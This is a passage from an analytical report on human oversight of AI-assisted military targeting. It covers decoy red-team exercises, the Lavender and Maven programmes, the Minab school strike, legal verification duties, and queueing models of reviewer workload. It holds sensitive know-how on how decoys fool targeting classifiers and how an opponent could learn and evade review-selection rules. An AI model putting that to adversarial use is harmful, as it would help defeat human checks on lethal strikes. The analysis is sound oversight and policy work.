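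### What a clean record proves

A small exercise in which reviewers catch every decoy sounds like a triumph, but it proves surprisingly little. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that remains reasonably plausible is the one that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

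The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. The approximation works well once *n* reaches about 30.

| Trials without a miss | Miss rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% (the 3/*n* rule gives 30%) |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

A reviewer who catches every decoy in 30 trials could still have a true miss rate of about one in ten. A single miss in those 30 trials would raise the upper limit on the miss rate (one-sided, 95% confidence) to about 15%.

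Only decoys that fool the software test the reviewers. If the red team stages 30 decoys and no strike follows, up to 10% of such decoys might still lead to a strike. But if only 12 of the 30 fooled the software, the reviewers' own miss rate could be as high as 22%. Trials also have to be independent. Flying past the same balloon 30 times in the same weather is closer to one trial than to 30, because whatever gave the balloon away the first time probably did so every time.

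The rule applies only to the kinds of deception used in the exercise. For example, error-free trials with inflatables, however many, don't establish an upper limit on how often a painted pattern will get through.

### Announced and unannounced tests

Exercises in which reviewers are warned about decoys measure how well they can spot them when they are looking, while unannounced exercises measure how well they do on an ordinary day. Comparing the two scores helps to identify the cause of a low one. Reviewers who catch 80% of decoys when warned and 50% when not can evidently see the clues, so the unit should look at workload, habits and how rarely they meet a decoy. If they catch 50% either way, they need better imagery or better training.

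Unannounced exercises are more dangerous in targeting than at an airport. Weapons software that accepts only nominations from a live sensor won't prevent a strike, because a real drone is filming the decoy, so something else must make the strike impossible. The safest arrangement is to hold the exercise on a closed range with no armed weapon in reach and send the approved order to a simulated launcher. A controller who knows about the test should also sit at the last step before firing, in case a forgotten connection carries the order to a real battery.

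These precautions can reveal the exercise, since reviewers will notice that the video shows a familiar training ground. A reasonable compromise is to tell reviewers that an exercise will happen within the next three months, without naming the day, and to mix its video with ordinary video from the same range. Airport screeners work with TIP on similar terms.

Commanders should also avoid punishing reviewers for their individual scores on unannounced tests, at least at first. If missing a decoy can end a career, reviewers will warn each other about the next exercise or start rejecting every target.

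### The opponent after the exercise

An exercise gives a result for one set of decoys, one version of the software and one group of reviewers. An opponent who finds that inflatable decoys no longer work will try something else, possibly within weeks.

Directive 3000.09 partly allows for this. It requires the services to watch for changes in the operational environment that call for more testing, and to check that engineers can rapidly reprogram a system with new data. An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if the expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. But reprogramming the classifier quickly does not help a reviewer who is still looking for the seams on last year's decoys. The unit should retest reviewer and classifier together whenever it captures a new kind of decoy or finds that it has struck one.

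The red team should also be free to invent new deceptions, since scores on repeated ones rise as everyone learns them. It also helps to keep the team separate from the software supplier, which has an interest in the attacks failing.

### The cost in time

These exercises add almost nothing to the time that each live nomination takes. They cost range time, skilled people and delay before fielding.

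To estimate a catch rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points, a unit needs about 96 decoys that fool the software. If 40% of decoys fool the software, the red team has to stage 240. At a dozen a day, that would take 20 days on the range, plus time for the genuine launchers. A better classifier makes the exercise longer, because the team would have to stage 960 decoys if only 10% fooled it.

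Recording everything saves some of this. Reviewers who were not at the exercise can judge the recordings later, which takes each of them a little over three hours for 96 nominations at two minutes apiece. Engineers can also run new versions of the software on the same recordings to see which decoys still get through. But replaying recordings does not test the handovers, so the unit would still need some live runs.

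Skilled people may be scarcer than range time. The Pentagon's independent testing office had 15 of about 110 fast-track weapons programmes on its oversight list in February 2026, according to a GAO report covered by Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). These programmes skip some of the usual steps to field weapons sooner, so a month of red-team trials is an obvious thing to cut. Delay puts troops at risk if they are under fire without the software, and the directive allows waivers of senior review for urgent military need.

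A unit already at war can hardly spare 20 days on a range. It could instead stage ten decoys a month behind its own lines and pool the results, which would give 60 trials in half a year. By then both the software and the opponent's decoys will probably have changed, so the pooled score could easily overstate performance against current decoys.

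## Target review in Gaza and Iran: how much time reviewers get

Most public information about human review of machine-selected targets in war comes from Israel's campaign in Gaza, which began in October 2023, and the American campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Israeli and American officials say that people check the targets. Neither military appears to have published how long a review takes or how often reviewers reject a proposed target, so the available figures come from anonymous officers, press reports and calculations.

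### Twenty seconds per person in Gaza

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. They described a program called Lavender, which scored people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants. They said it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war.

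Officers said the army checked several hundred of Lavender's selections by hand, found about 90% of them correct, and then let officers use its lists without examining the underlying intelligence. When Lavender marked a suspected junior militant, a reviewer spent about 20 seconds on him before approving an attack, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. One officer said he reviewed dozens of targets a day and added nothing except a stamp of approval.

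Twenty seconds can be enough when the image in front of the reviewer contains the answer. Operators in the Air Force's 1998 radar experiment needed only about four seconds to decide whether an image contained a missile launcher. The officers said that Lavender sometimes marked police officers, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, people who shared a name with a militant, and people whose phone had once belonged to one. Many of those people were men, and a check of the target's sex would let all of those men through, however long it took. A militant who guessed how the software worked could have caused the same error on purpose by giving his phone away, and the reviewer would almost certainly have accepted the resulting nomination.

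The Israeli military disputed this account in a statement to The Guardian. The military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists and described the program as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would be lawful.

Both accounts could be partly true, since a directive can require an independent examination that busy officers skip. The six officers are anonymous, but they had first-hand experience and gave specific descriptions. The Guardian's coverage relied on the same interviews, so it is not an independent source for the 20-second figure. The figure is best treated as credible testimony about some reviewers in the first weeks of the war, and may not describe the whole campaign.

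One of the officers defended the practice by saying that war leaves no time to investigate every target. The lack of time looks more like a result of staffing decisions. Spending 20 minutes on each of 37,000 people would take about 12,300 hours, which 100 analysts reviewing cases eight hours a day could finish in a little over two weeks. Twenty minutes might not be enough to find a wrongly attributed phone, but it would give an analyst some time to check.

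### A thousand targets in a day

According to the Arms Control Association, senior American officials said that in the Iran war the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons. Reports differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that ran inside Maven. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* says that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) says that Claude "does not directly create targets" and works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. A list of finished targets encourages reviewers to approve it, but an analyst given points of interest still has to establish what each one is.

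Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, said his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and insisted that humans approved the strikes, according to a summary in Particle.news' *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*. This is the official position, but it doesn't show how thorough the approvals were.

The pace of strikes also doesn't show how much time reviewers had for each target, because the number of reviewers is not public. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, which is too fast for one person to check any of them properly, but a large staff could do it. At 30 minutes per target, with the European screeners' pattern of 20 minutes on and 10 off, the unit would need 32 reviewers on duty at all times. That is a lot of analysts, but not an impossible number for the United States.

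Much of the review presumably also took place before the war. American officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years, which should have left plenty of time to check fixed sites but also meant that some of the intelligence was old. The Washington Post, as relayed in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, reported that the military added hundreds of locations to its lists in the weeks before the attack, greatly enlarging the database that people had to review.

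### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, during lessons. The local prosecutor's final count was 156 dead, including 120 pupils, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). Earlier reports gave up to about 180 dead.

The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. It had once been inside the base's perimeter, but a wall built sometime between 2013 and 2016 separated the two, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images reported by Air Force Times. By 2026 the school had a website and was active on social media.

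Press accounts of the cause are fairly consistent. In March The New York Times reported a preliminary finding that Central Command had fired at coordinates from a Defense Intelligence Agency database, which still listed the school as part of the base. The Washington Post (2026) reported that officials thought the building was an arms depot, and one person familiar with the strike described "some confusion on why it was on the target list". The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the people preparing the strike missed the analyst's note, and the military's systems did not share information with one another.

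In July, CNN added a more damaging claim, that senior commanders had bypassed warnings in the database that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. Press TV, an Iranian state outlet with an interest in the story, relayed the claim in *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), so it needs confirmation from the investigation.

As of early December, the Pentagon does not appear to have published the results of that investigation. An American official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that it had struck the site of the school. In May, Cooper said the Pentagon was "coming to an end" of its inquiry, according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). The results were still unreleased in July, and the military had also delayed a separate intelligence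 review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 15 October, Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon would withhold the results until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also reported this.

In September, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching indiscriminate attacks, including the one on the "clearly identifiable" school, according to Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026). The mission considered leaving the database out of date worse than negligence. The State Department dismissed the report as not credible, according to Crust News.

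None of these accounts suggests that Iran deceived anyone. The building was a school and looked like one, so Minab is a case of failed verification, not evidence about decoys. It is still relevant to human review because the machine's information was wrong and people approved the strike even though the correct information existed.

### What AI contributed to the strike

Investigators considered early on whether AI models or other data-processing software had caused the mistake, according to The New York Times. Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), an article in Semafor, reports that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* says that the internal inquiry, as the Times described it, attributed the strike to human error and denied that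 the technology had caused it.

By October the reported findings had changed. According to Crust News's summary of the Bloomberg story, the unpublished investigation blames flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and overreliance on AI.

These findings can be reconciled. A person who accepts a stale entry because the software presented it as reliable has both made a human error and relied too much on the software. Völkerrechtsblog similarly argues that separating human error from the technology may be a mistake, because targeting systems shape how people process intelligence and make decisions.

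But "overreliance" could mean, for example, that Maven nominated the school from the old database entry, or that people nominated it themselves and assumed that software had checked whether the entry was current. More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in a letter of 12 March whether anyone had used Maven to identify the school as a target, and the Pentagon does not seem to have answered publicly. Reporting by several news organisations strongly supports the claim that the data was outdated, but until the Pentagon publishes its findings, the claim that AI played a part rests on one reported phrase.

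The error was also one that some of the usual remedies would have missed. A second reviewer who read the same database entry would have repeated the mistake, and more time to study the entry would not have helped. A recent satellite picture or an internet search would probably have raised doubts. The picture would have shown the wall, and perhaps a playground.

### Everything feasible to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, obliges those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is lawful. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the treaty, but most international lawyers regard the duty as customary law that binds every state. The American military's manual on the law of war also accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

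States usually read "feasible" as practically possible in the circumstances at the time, including the military circumstances. The duty therefore concerns how people checked. An attacker who checked properly and was still mistaken has not necessarily broken the law, while one who checked nothing may have broken it even if the target turned out to be lawful.

When a machine nominates a target, somebody therefore still has to assess the software's output. In Sari's four-part version of the duty, the failure at Minab came in gathering information and judging its reliability. The legal classification followed correctly from the false information that the site was an arms depot, which is a military objective. Under another rule in the Protocol, an attacker who doubts whether a school is in military use must presume that it is not. But this presumption does little good if the screen shows a depot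 and nobody doubts it, so the duty to verify has to create doubt by making someone check.

Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, applies the duty to Minab most strictly. He points out that the school had not been a military facility for a decade and that anyone could have verified that it was civilian. He argues that failing to maintain current, verified intelligence before striking a fixed site itself violated Article 57 (quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited*, 2026). Amnesty International similarly said the strike raised concerns that US forces had not done everything feasible, according to Dawn's *Minab school strike violated humanitarian law*.

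Others left more questions open. Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, set out the applicable law and listed points for the investigation to address. The introduction to his article also raised the question of why Iran would put a school beside a military base. That is a fair question about Iran's duty to keep civilians away from military objectives, but a defender's failure in that duty does not release the attacker from the duty to check the target. Amann and Dannenbaum (2026), in *The U.S. Strike on Minab's Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School*, were still working through the evidence in mid-November.

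### Whether a chosen pace can excuse less checking

Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks in June, argues that a military that deliberately shortens the time for verification cannot use the lack of time to excuse missing precautions. If feasibility depends on circumstances, a commander might otherwise argue that a fast campaign makes long checks infeasible.

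This seems right as a general principle, since otherwise a military could reduce its legal duties by buying faster software. But a fast pace can have military value. On the first day of a war, an attacker may want to destroy missile launchers before they fire or disperse, and the definition of feasibility allows for military considerations.

The value of speed depends heavily on the target, though. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about one minute and believed a missile was coming at them. A drone operator watching a launcher may have 10 minutes before it drives into a tunnel. But if a building has stood in the same place for years, analysts can check it the week before, even if surprise requires hitting it in the first hour. Orenstein's argument is limited in this way because he is writing about a fixed installation in an area where American forces could gather intelligence.

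A unit could apply the distinction by basing the required check on how soon the target might move or fire. Fixed sites would need imagery from the last few days, even when many targets are awaiting review. That rule would have applied to the school, and it would sacrifice little military advantage.

Better software can speed up targeting, but it can also raise the legal standard for commanders, because it should make more checks feasible. If a program can search a region's school websites and compare new satellite images with old ones in a few minutes, a commander who has it will find it harder to say that such a check was impractical.

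### The September hearing

On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. According to the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), its co-chairs, the Democrat James McGovern and the Republican Chris Smith, hosted five witnesses:

- Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA
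- Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance
- Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch
- Joe Chapa, a research fellow in applied ethics at the University of Massachusetts Boston

The witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI helps to make (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The commission had asked them to discuss gaps in governance and opportunities for policymakers. Two of the five witnesses work for organisations that had already taken positions on verification. Human Rights Watch did so in its June briefing, and Amnesty had called for a thorough and transparent investigation of Minab.

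Nobody on the panel represented the Pentagon or a company that sells targeting software, so the hearing included no official reply to the critics' claims. The closest thing to one came from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who had told a Senate hearing on 30 April that AI provides an advantage in "targeting cycles", among other things, and that the United States had to stay ahead (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). That argument concerns military advantage and does not address whether a reviewer can authenticate a target at that speed.

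### Speed, rubber stamps and redesign

There is more to the case for speed than Hegseth's one sentence. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for urgent attention to the dangers of autonomous targeting, but it accepts that a serious case exists, because AI processes information at scales and speeds that no human team can match. A slow review can also kill people, since a launcher that escapes may fire at a city that evening. Software might also improve accuracy. A well-connected system should have found the lost note about Minab, and The Decoder observes that AI is supposed to close such gaps. One of the Israeli officers told Abraham that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

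These are good reasons to want the software but weaker reasons to want short reviews, because the time saved in finding a target could be used to check it. Neither military has published the error rates that would show whether faster targeting has been more accurate. If 1% of nominations were wrong and reviewers caught half of those, a force that struck 1,000 approved targets a day would hit about five wrong ones each day. At 100 a day, it would take about ten days to hit that many.

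Critics reply that review at this pace is a formality. An essay from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington advocacy group, says that a person who has to approve a thousand recommendations in a day is rubber-stamping them, and that the war in Gaza has already raised this concern among human rights investigators. The officers' testimony about Lavender supports that view for some reviewers. The evidence for Iran is weaker, because with enough analysts, each of a thousand strikes could get a real check. Minab shows that at least one approval failed badly, but not how typical that was.

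Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, takes a position between these views, arguing that Western militaries cannot keep their present form of oversight while targeting at machine speed and should redesign it rather than abandon it. Under his proposal, allied governments would agree now on which judgements must stay human, and the software that speeds up targeting would also have to strengthen oversight. He draws on British practice, in which a legal adviser advises on whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser on whether it should. A lawful strike may still split a coalition or lose the cooperation of local people, and no fixed rule can decide whether to carry it out.

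Concentrating people's time on selected decisions fits the evidence on workload better than giving every nomination the same few seconds. Whether to strike is a suitable decision to reserve for people, but they would also have to judge whether the evidence about what the target is today is good enough. At Minab, a legal adviser and a policy adviser could both have reasoned well and still approved the attack, because both would have started from the belief that the building was a depot.

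A software warning is not enough. If CNN's account is right, the database displayed a warning that its intelligence was old, and commanders proceeded anyway. Skitka's students likewise followed wrong instructions just as often when the word "Verify" appeared beside them. It would be safer to lock the approve button for a fixed site, as for a suspected launcher, and to require a check of a recent image before unlocking it. Commanders could still override the lock for a target that was about to fire, but the system would record the name of whoever did so.

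### Which measures are known to be in use

Almost nothing is public about whether either military uses the six measures. Israel's stated rule that analysts must examine each target independently comes closest to requiring inspection of the underlying evidence, but the officers who spoke to Abraham said this did not happen for junior militants. The army's hand check of several hundred Lavender selections tested the software, not whether reviewers would catch the 10% that were wrong.

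The Pentagon's weapons directive calls for trained operators and realistic testing, though it may not cover Maven. Several people, including legal advisers, normally review a strike, but they are not blind second reviewers and may all work from the same file. No public reports from either campaign describe injected test targets, limits on the number of nominations per reviewer, or exercises that scored analysts and software together, though some of these measures may exist in secret.

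Outside experts are still trying to find out how much time reviewers get. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) lists questions, drawn up in November, for legislators to ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Members of Congress have also made proposals this year, and Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) examines them for signs of emerging safeguards.

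It would be useful for the Pentagon to publish the share of nominations its reviewers refused and the median time they took, which it could do without naming any targets. A refusal rate near zero would be hard to interpret unless errors had been planted among the nominations. After Minab, an obvious error to plant would be a building whose database entry is ten years out of date.

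## A worked example: combining the measures in one review cell

The numbers in this example are invented, since no real ones are public. Six reviewers share one queue. Each day the software sends them 300 nominations, 9 of which result from deception. A review takes three minutes. Each reviewer misses 30% of the nominations that result from deception and wrongly refuses 5% of correct ones.

With one review per nomination, the work takes 15 reviewer-hours a day. Each day the reviewers refuse about 15 of the 291 genuine targets and pass an average of 2.7 deceptions, or 81 over a 30-day month.

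### A second reviewer for everything

A blind second review of every nomination doubles the work to 30 hours. If the two reviewers' misses are independent, 0.8 deceptions pass each day. If their misses have a correlation of 0.5, the formula for correlated misses gives about 1.8.

If either reviewer can stop a strike, false rejections rise from about 15 a day to 28 if the reviewers' judgments are independent, and to 21 if their correlation is 0.5. Correlation weakens the protection, but it also leads to fewer false rejections than independence would, because the two reviewers tend to object to the same launchers.

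At a correlation of 0.5, the 15 extra hours stop about one more deception a day. Cutting each reviewer's miss rate from 30% to 20% would have the same effect. Nobody has tested whether one extra minute per review could achieve that cut, but if it could, it would take only five extra hours a day.

The gain can also disappear. Cymek's paired monitors caught 25% fewer failures. If these reviewers' detection rate fell by the same proportion, each would miss 47.5% of deceptions. About 3.2 a day would get through, which is worse than having no second reviewer.

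### A second reviewer for a third of the nominations

Suppose instead that the cell gives a second review to only 100 of the 300 nominations, chosen because they come from sectors where the opponent has recently used decoys. First and second reviews together then take 20 hours. If those 100 contain six of the nine deceptions, about 2.1 of the nine pass at a correlation of 0.5. Stopping each extra deception takes about 8 reviewer-hours, compared with 16 when every nomination gets a second review.

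Mammogram screening suggests that selection can be much more accurate than this when nobody is trying to defeat it. Among the first 39,996 women screened with AI in the Swedish MASAI trial, the software sent 2,875 (7%) to two readers. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that this group contained 208 of the 244 cancers that screening found.

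An opponent who knows how the cell chooses can put every decoy where it will get only one review:

| Arrangement | Reviewer-hours | Deceptions passed, independent misses | Deceptions passed, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review each | 15 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Second review of everything | 30 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Second review of a third, holding two thirds of the deceptions | 20 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| Second review of a random third | 20 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
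| Second review of a third, which the opponent avoids | 20 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

In the last row, the cell spends five extra hours a day, stops nothing, and refuses two more genuine targets than it would with one review each.

Choosing by a rule beats a random draw only if the chosen third contains more than a third of the deceptions. Kantor and Roberts (2025), in *Randomization to Reduce Terror Threats at Large Venues*, similarly advise security directors that an extra check on 30% of cases adds very little if people can predict and avoid it, but about 30% of its full benefit if the choice is random. They also warn that a pattern such as picking every tenth visitor is not random. An accomplice can go through first, count who gets stopped and tell the others where to stand in line.

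A rule based on the cell's own records is harder for an opponent to discover than one based on the classifier's score. An opponent who could observe only strikes would have to notice that 30% of decoys draw a missile in one place and 19.5% in another. Telling those rates apart with reasonable confidence would take about 260 decoys in each place, counting only decoys that fooled the software. At nine such decoys a day across both places, that would take nearly two months, though a leak or a good guess would reveal the rule much sooner.

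The cell can hedge by giving second reviews to 50 of the 100 suspicious nominations and 50 of the other nominations, all chosen at random. At a correlation of 0.5, about 2.3 deceptions pass if the opponent has not learned the rule and 2.5 if the opponent avoids it completely. A computer should make the draw. One security director told Kantor and Roberts that staff supposed to choose screening lanes at random often took them in turn.

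Reviewers should not know which group a nomination came from. Radiologists in the MASAI breast-screening trial were deliberately told, because Lång and colleagues expected them to recall fewer healthy women when they saw a low risk score and miss fewer cancers when they saw a high one. In targeting, a "low risk" label would make reviewers quicker to approve the nominations where a well-informed opponent has put the decoys.

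### Nine planted tests a day

Nine planted decoys a day add 27 minutes of work if each gets one review. Adding nine planted genuine targets to measure false rejections would take another 27 minutes.

Each reviewer sees an average of one and a half planted decoys a day, so one reviewer takes about 67 days to see 100. The whole cell sees 100 in about 11 days. If it catches 70 of them, its true catch rate is probably within 9 percentage points of 70%. By then each reviewer has judged about 17 decoys, and the margin of error on each person's score is 22 points either way, which is too wide to judge individuals reliably. Each reviewer would need 143 days to complete the 214 tests that gave a reliability of 0.8 at the European airport.

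A war may end before reviewers have judged enough planted decoys for the cell to measure each person's accuracy precisely. After a month, each reviewer would have judged 45, which gives a margin of error of 13 percentage points. The cell should therefore measure individuals before deployment and the group during it. Before deployment, each reviewer could judge 100 decoys and 100 genuine targets in about 10 hours. People miss rare items more often than common ones (the prevalence effect), and decoys would make up half of this test, so the scores would probably overstate how well reviewers will do in deployment. They would still show who needs more training.

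Even the cell's own score is slow to show a real change, because a fall from 70% to 60% between one 11-day period and the next could easily be chance. If the opponent has just introduced a new decoy, the cell could temporarily plant 30 tests a day, which would take an hour and a half a day and produce 100 results in just over three days.

Second reviews cannot replace planted tests for measuring the catch rate. Kantor and Roberts give the example of a stadium where screeners catch 70% of about 30 forbidden items. Searching a random tenth of the people who got through would turn up roughly one missed item per event, far too few to estimate the catch rate. The review cell has the same problem. With a random third of nominations reviewed twice and a correlation of 0.5, every three days the second reviewers would catch about one deception that the first had approved. They would also refuse about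 seven genuine targets that the first had approved, and often nobody could tell the deception from the genuine targets.

The two measures work well together. If two people judge every planted decoy, the extra work takes 54 minutes a day and each reviewer reaches 100 tests in about 33 days. The cell can also count how often both reviewers miss the same decoy, which lets it measure the correlation between their misses instead of guessing it.

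### Why waiting time rises so steeply

Suppose all six reviewers work the same eight-hour shift with the European pattern of breaks, which keeps four of them at their screens at a time. The cell can then do 32 hours of reviewing per shift. A second review of everything needs 30 hours, so in theory the cell has enough time.

In practice the queue would be long. Nominations arrive unevenly, and some take longer than others. A cell with plenty of slack clears a small cluster of arrivals within minutes, but a cell that is nearly always busy is still working on one cluster when the next arrives. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue &amp; AI*, apply a standard result from queueing theory to people who review AI output:

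$$\text{average wait} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \times \frac{1+c^2}{2} \times \text{average time per review}$$

Here ρ is the share of reviewing capacity in use, and *c* is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. The first term makes waits rise steeply as the cell nears full capacity. It is 1 when the cell is busy half the time, 9 at 90% and 99 at 99%. At 100% the queue grows without limit.

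The formula is for a single reviewer. As a rough guide, the four people at their screens can count as one very fast reviewer who finishes every 45 seconds. With fairly variable review times (*c* = 1), the waits are:

| Arrangement | Hours of review per shift | Capacity in use | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review each | 15 | 47% | 40 seconds |
| Second review of a third | 20 | 63% | 1¼ minutes |
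| Second review of everything | 30 | 94% | 11 minutes |
| Second review of everything, plus nine planted decoys judged twice | 30.9 | 97% | 21 minutes |

In the last row, 54 minutes of extra work nearly doubles the wait. The waits in the table are long-run averages, and a shift that starts with an empty queue may end before waits get that long. But the table doesn't account for a strike having to wait for the slower of its two reviews.

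### One busy hour

A surge does the most damage to a cell with no spare capacity. About 38 nominations normally arrive each hour. If that number doubles for one hour, a cell that reviews each nomination once can just keep up. A cell that reviews a third of them twice falls behind by an hour of work, which it clears in about 40 minutes once the surge ends.

The cell that reviews everything twice ends the hour with 35 nominations waiting. Under Little's law, the average time in a queue is the backlog divided by the completion rate. The cell completes 40 nominations an hour, so a new arrival waits about 52 minutes. Because ordinary work already takes up 94% of its time, the cell needs 14 hours to clear the backlog, which is longer than the time left in the shift.

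Cancelling breaks would clear it in about an hour and a half, so a commander will want to cancel them. Reviewers will also want to hurry. Bartolucci and Vivo argue that this need not be a bias or a lapse of discipline. In their model, a reviewer checks an item only if the chance that it contains an error is above

$$\pi^* = \frac{\theta}{\kappa K}.$$

*K* is the penalty for an error that gets through, and κ measures how quickly checking finds errors. The remaining term, θ, is the burden that a minute of checking places on everyone else in the queue, and it rises with congestion. A reviewer trying to do the best for the whole queue will therefore let more items through unchecked when the queue is long. In one of the paper's simulated cases, risky items became more common, which lengthened the queue and raised the threshold from about 11% to 33%, so the reviewers became less careful.

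This result is theoretical, with no data from real reviewers, but a flood of decoys does harm even if reviewers don't hurry. If all the extra nominations in that busy hour were decoys that had fooled the software, about 11 would get through a single review, four times the usual total for a day.

Targeting also lacks a warning of careless checking that office work has. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, errors that slip through come back later as extra work, so the queue eventually grows. A decoy that a reviewer wrongly approves does not come back, so the queue gets shorter and the cell looks efficient.

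Workload limits therefore hold during a surge only if some nominations wait or drop out. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) describes another way to relieve overloaded experts: let the software tolerate more errors and refer fewer doubtful cases to people. That may be reasonable for some decisions, but here it would mean strikes that nobody had reviewed. A nomination that runs out of time should count as refused.

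### Fixed and moving targets

Whether a target can wait 11 minutes, or 52, depends on how long it will stay where it is. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* defines time-sensitive targets as ones that need an immediate response. It describes them as "fleeting" targets that would have a large effect if attacked or could pose great danger to friendly forces. In *Meeting the Challenge of Elusive Ground Targets*, a summary of research for the Air Force by the think tank RAND, Vick, Moore and colleagues (2002) wanted the whole sequence from detection to attack to take "minutes rather than hours or days" for mobile missile launchers and small dispersed units.

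The hunt for Iraqi Scud launchers in 1991 shows how short the opportunity to strike can be. According to the Atlantic Council, which cites the RAND research, Iraq fired about 88 missiles and coalition forces saw 42 of the launches. Aircraft got close enough to release weapons in only eight cases, and nobody confirmed that any launcher was destroyed. Most of the 42 chances had probably gone before there was a strike to approve, so quicker review would not have saved them. But a review that took 11 minutes to begin could have made the coalition miss some of the eight.

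For a conflict like Kosovo, Vick and colleagues proposed that software filter the radar images and people examine what was left. An aircraft would then drop a small drone to send back close-up pictures before anyone decided to attack. This is a good defence against an inflatable launcher. For a war with China, however, they thought looser rules of engagement would probably make the extra visual check unnecessary. Those rules might permit the strike, but the decoys would be just as hard to recognise on radar.

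The cell can avoid much of this conflict by reviewing urgent nominations first. Suppose 60 of the 300 nominations are for targets that may soon move, and the other 240 are for buildings or other fixed sites. If reviewers always take the urgent ones first and still review everything twice, an urgent nomination waits about a minute on average. A fixed site waits about 14 minutes, which hardly matters. Even the 14 hours needed to clear the backlog after a surge would usually be acceptable for fixed sites.

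An opponent can make a decoy look urgent, for example by fitting a balloon with small tracks. Under this rule, looking urgent only moves the decoy up the queue, and it still gets two reviews. But too many urgent nominations would defeat the purpose. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal to limit the total hours an institution's reviewers work, points out that a special route for exceptions needs enough capacity of its own, or a second queue forms in front of it.

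The cell also has to judge urgency separately from the type of object. Air Force doctrine warns against assuming that fixed targets always allow time for planning and that mobile ones never do. Its example is a bridge, which becomes urgent if enemy troops are about to cross it and attack. A named person could therefore set a deadline for each nomination and give a reason for it, and the nomination would expire when the deadline passed.

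Reviewers can also wait for better evidence on fixed sites, such as a recent satellite picture. If that check takes 20 minutes, the cell has time for at most six a day when it reviews every nomination twice, but up to 36 when it gives only a third of them a second review.
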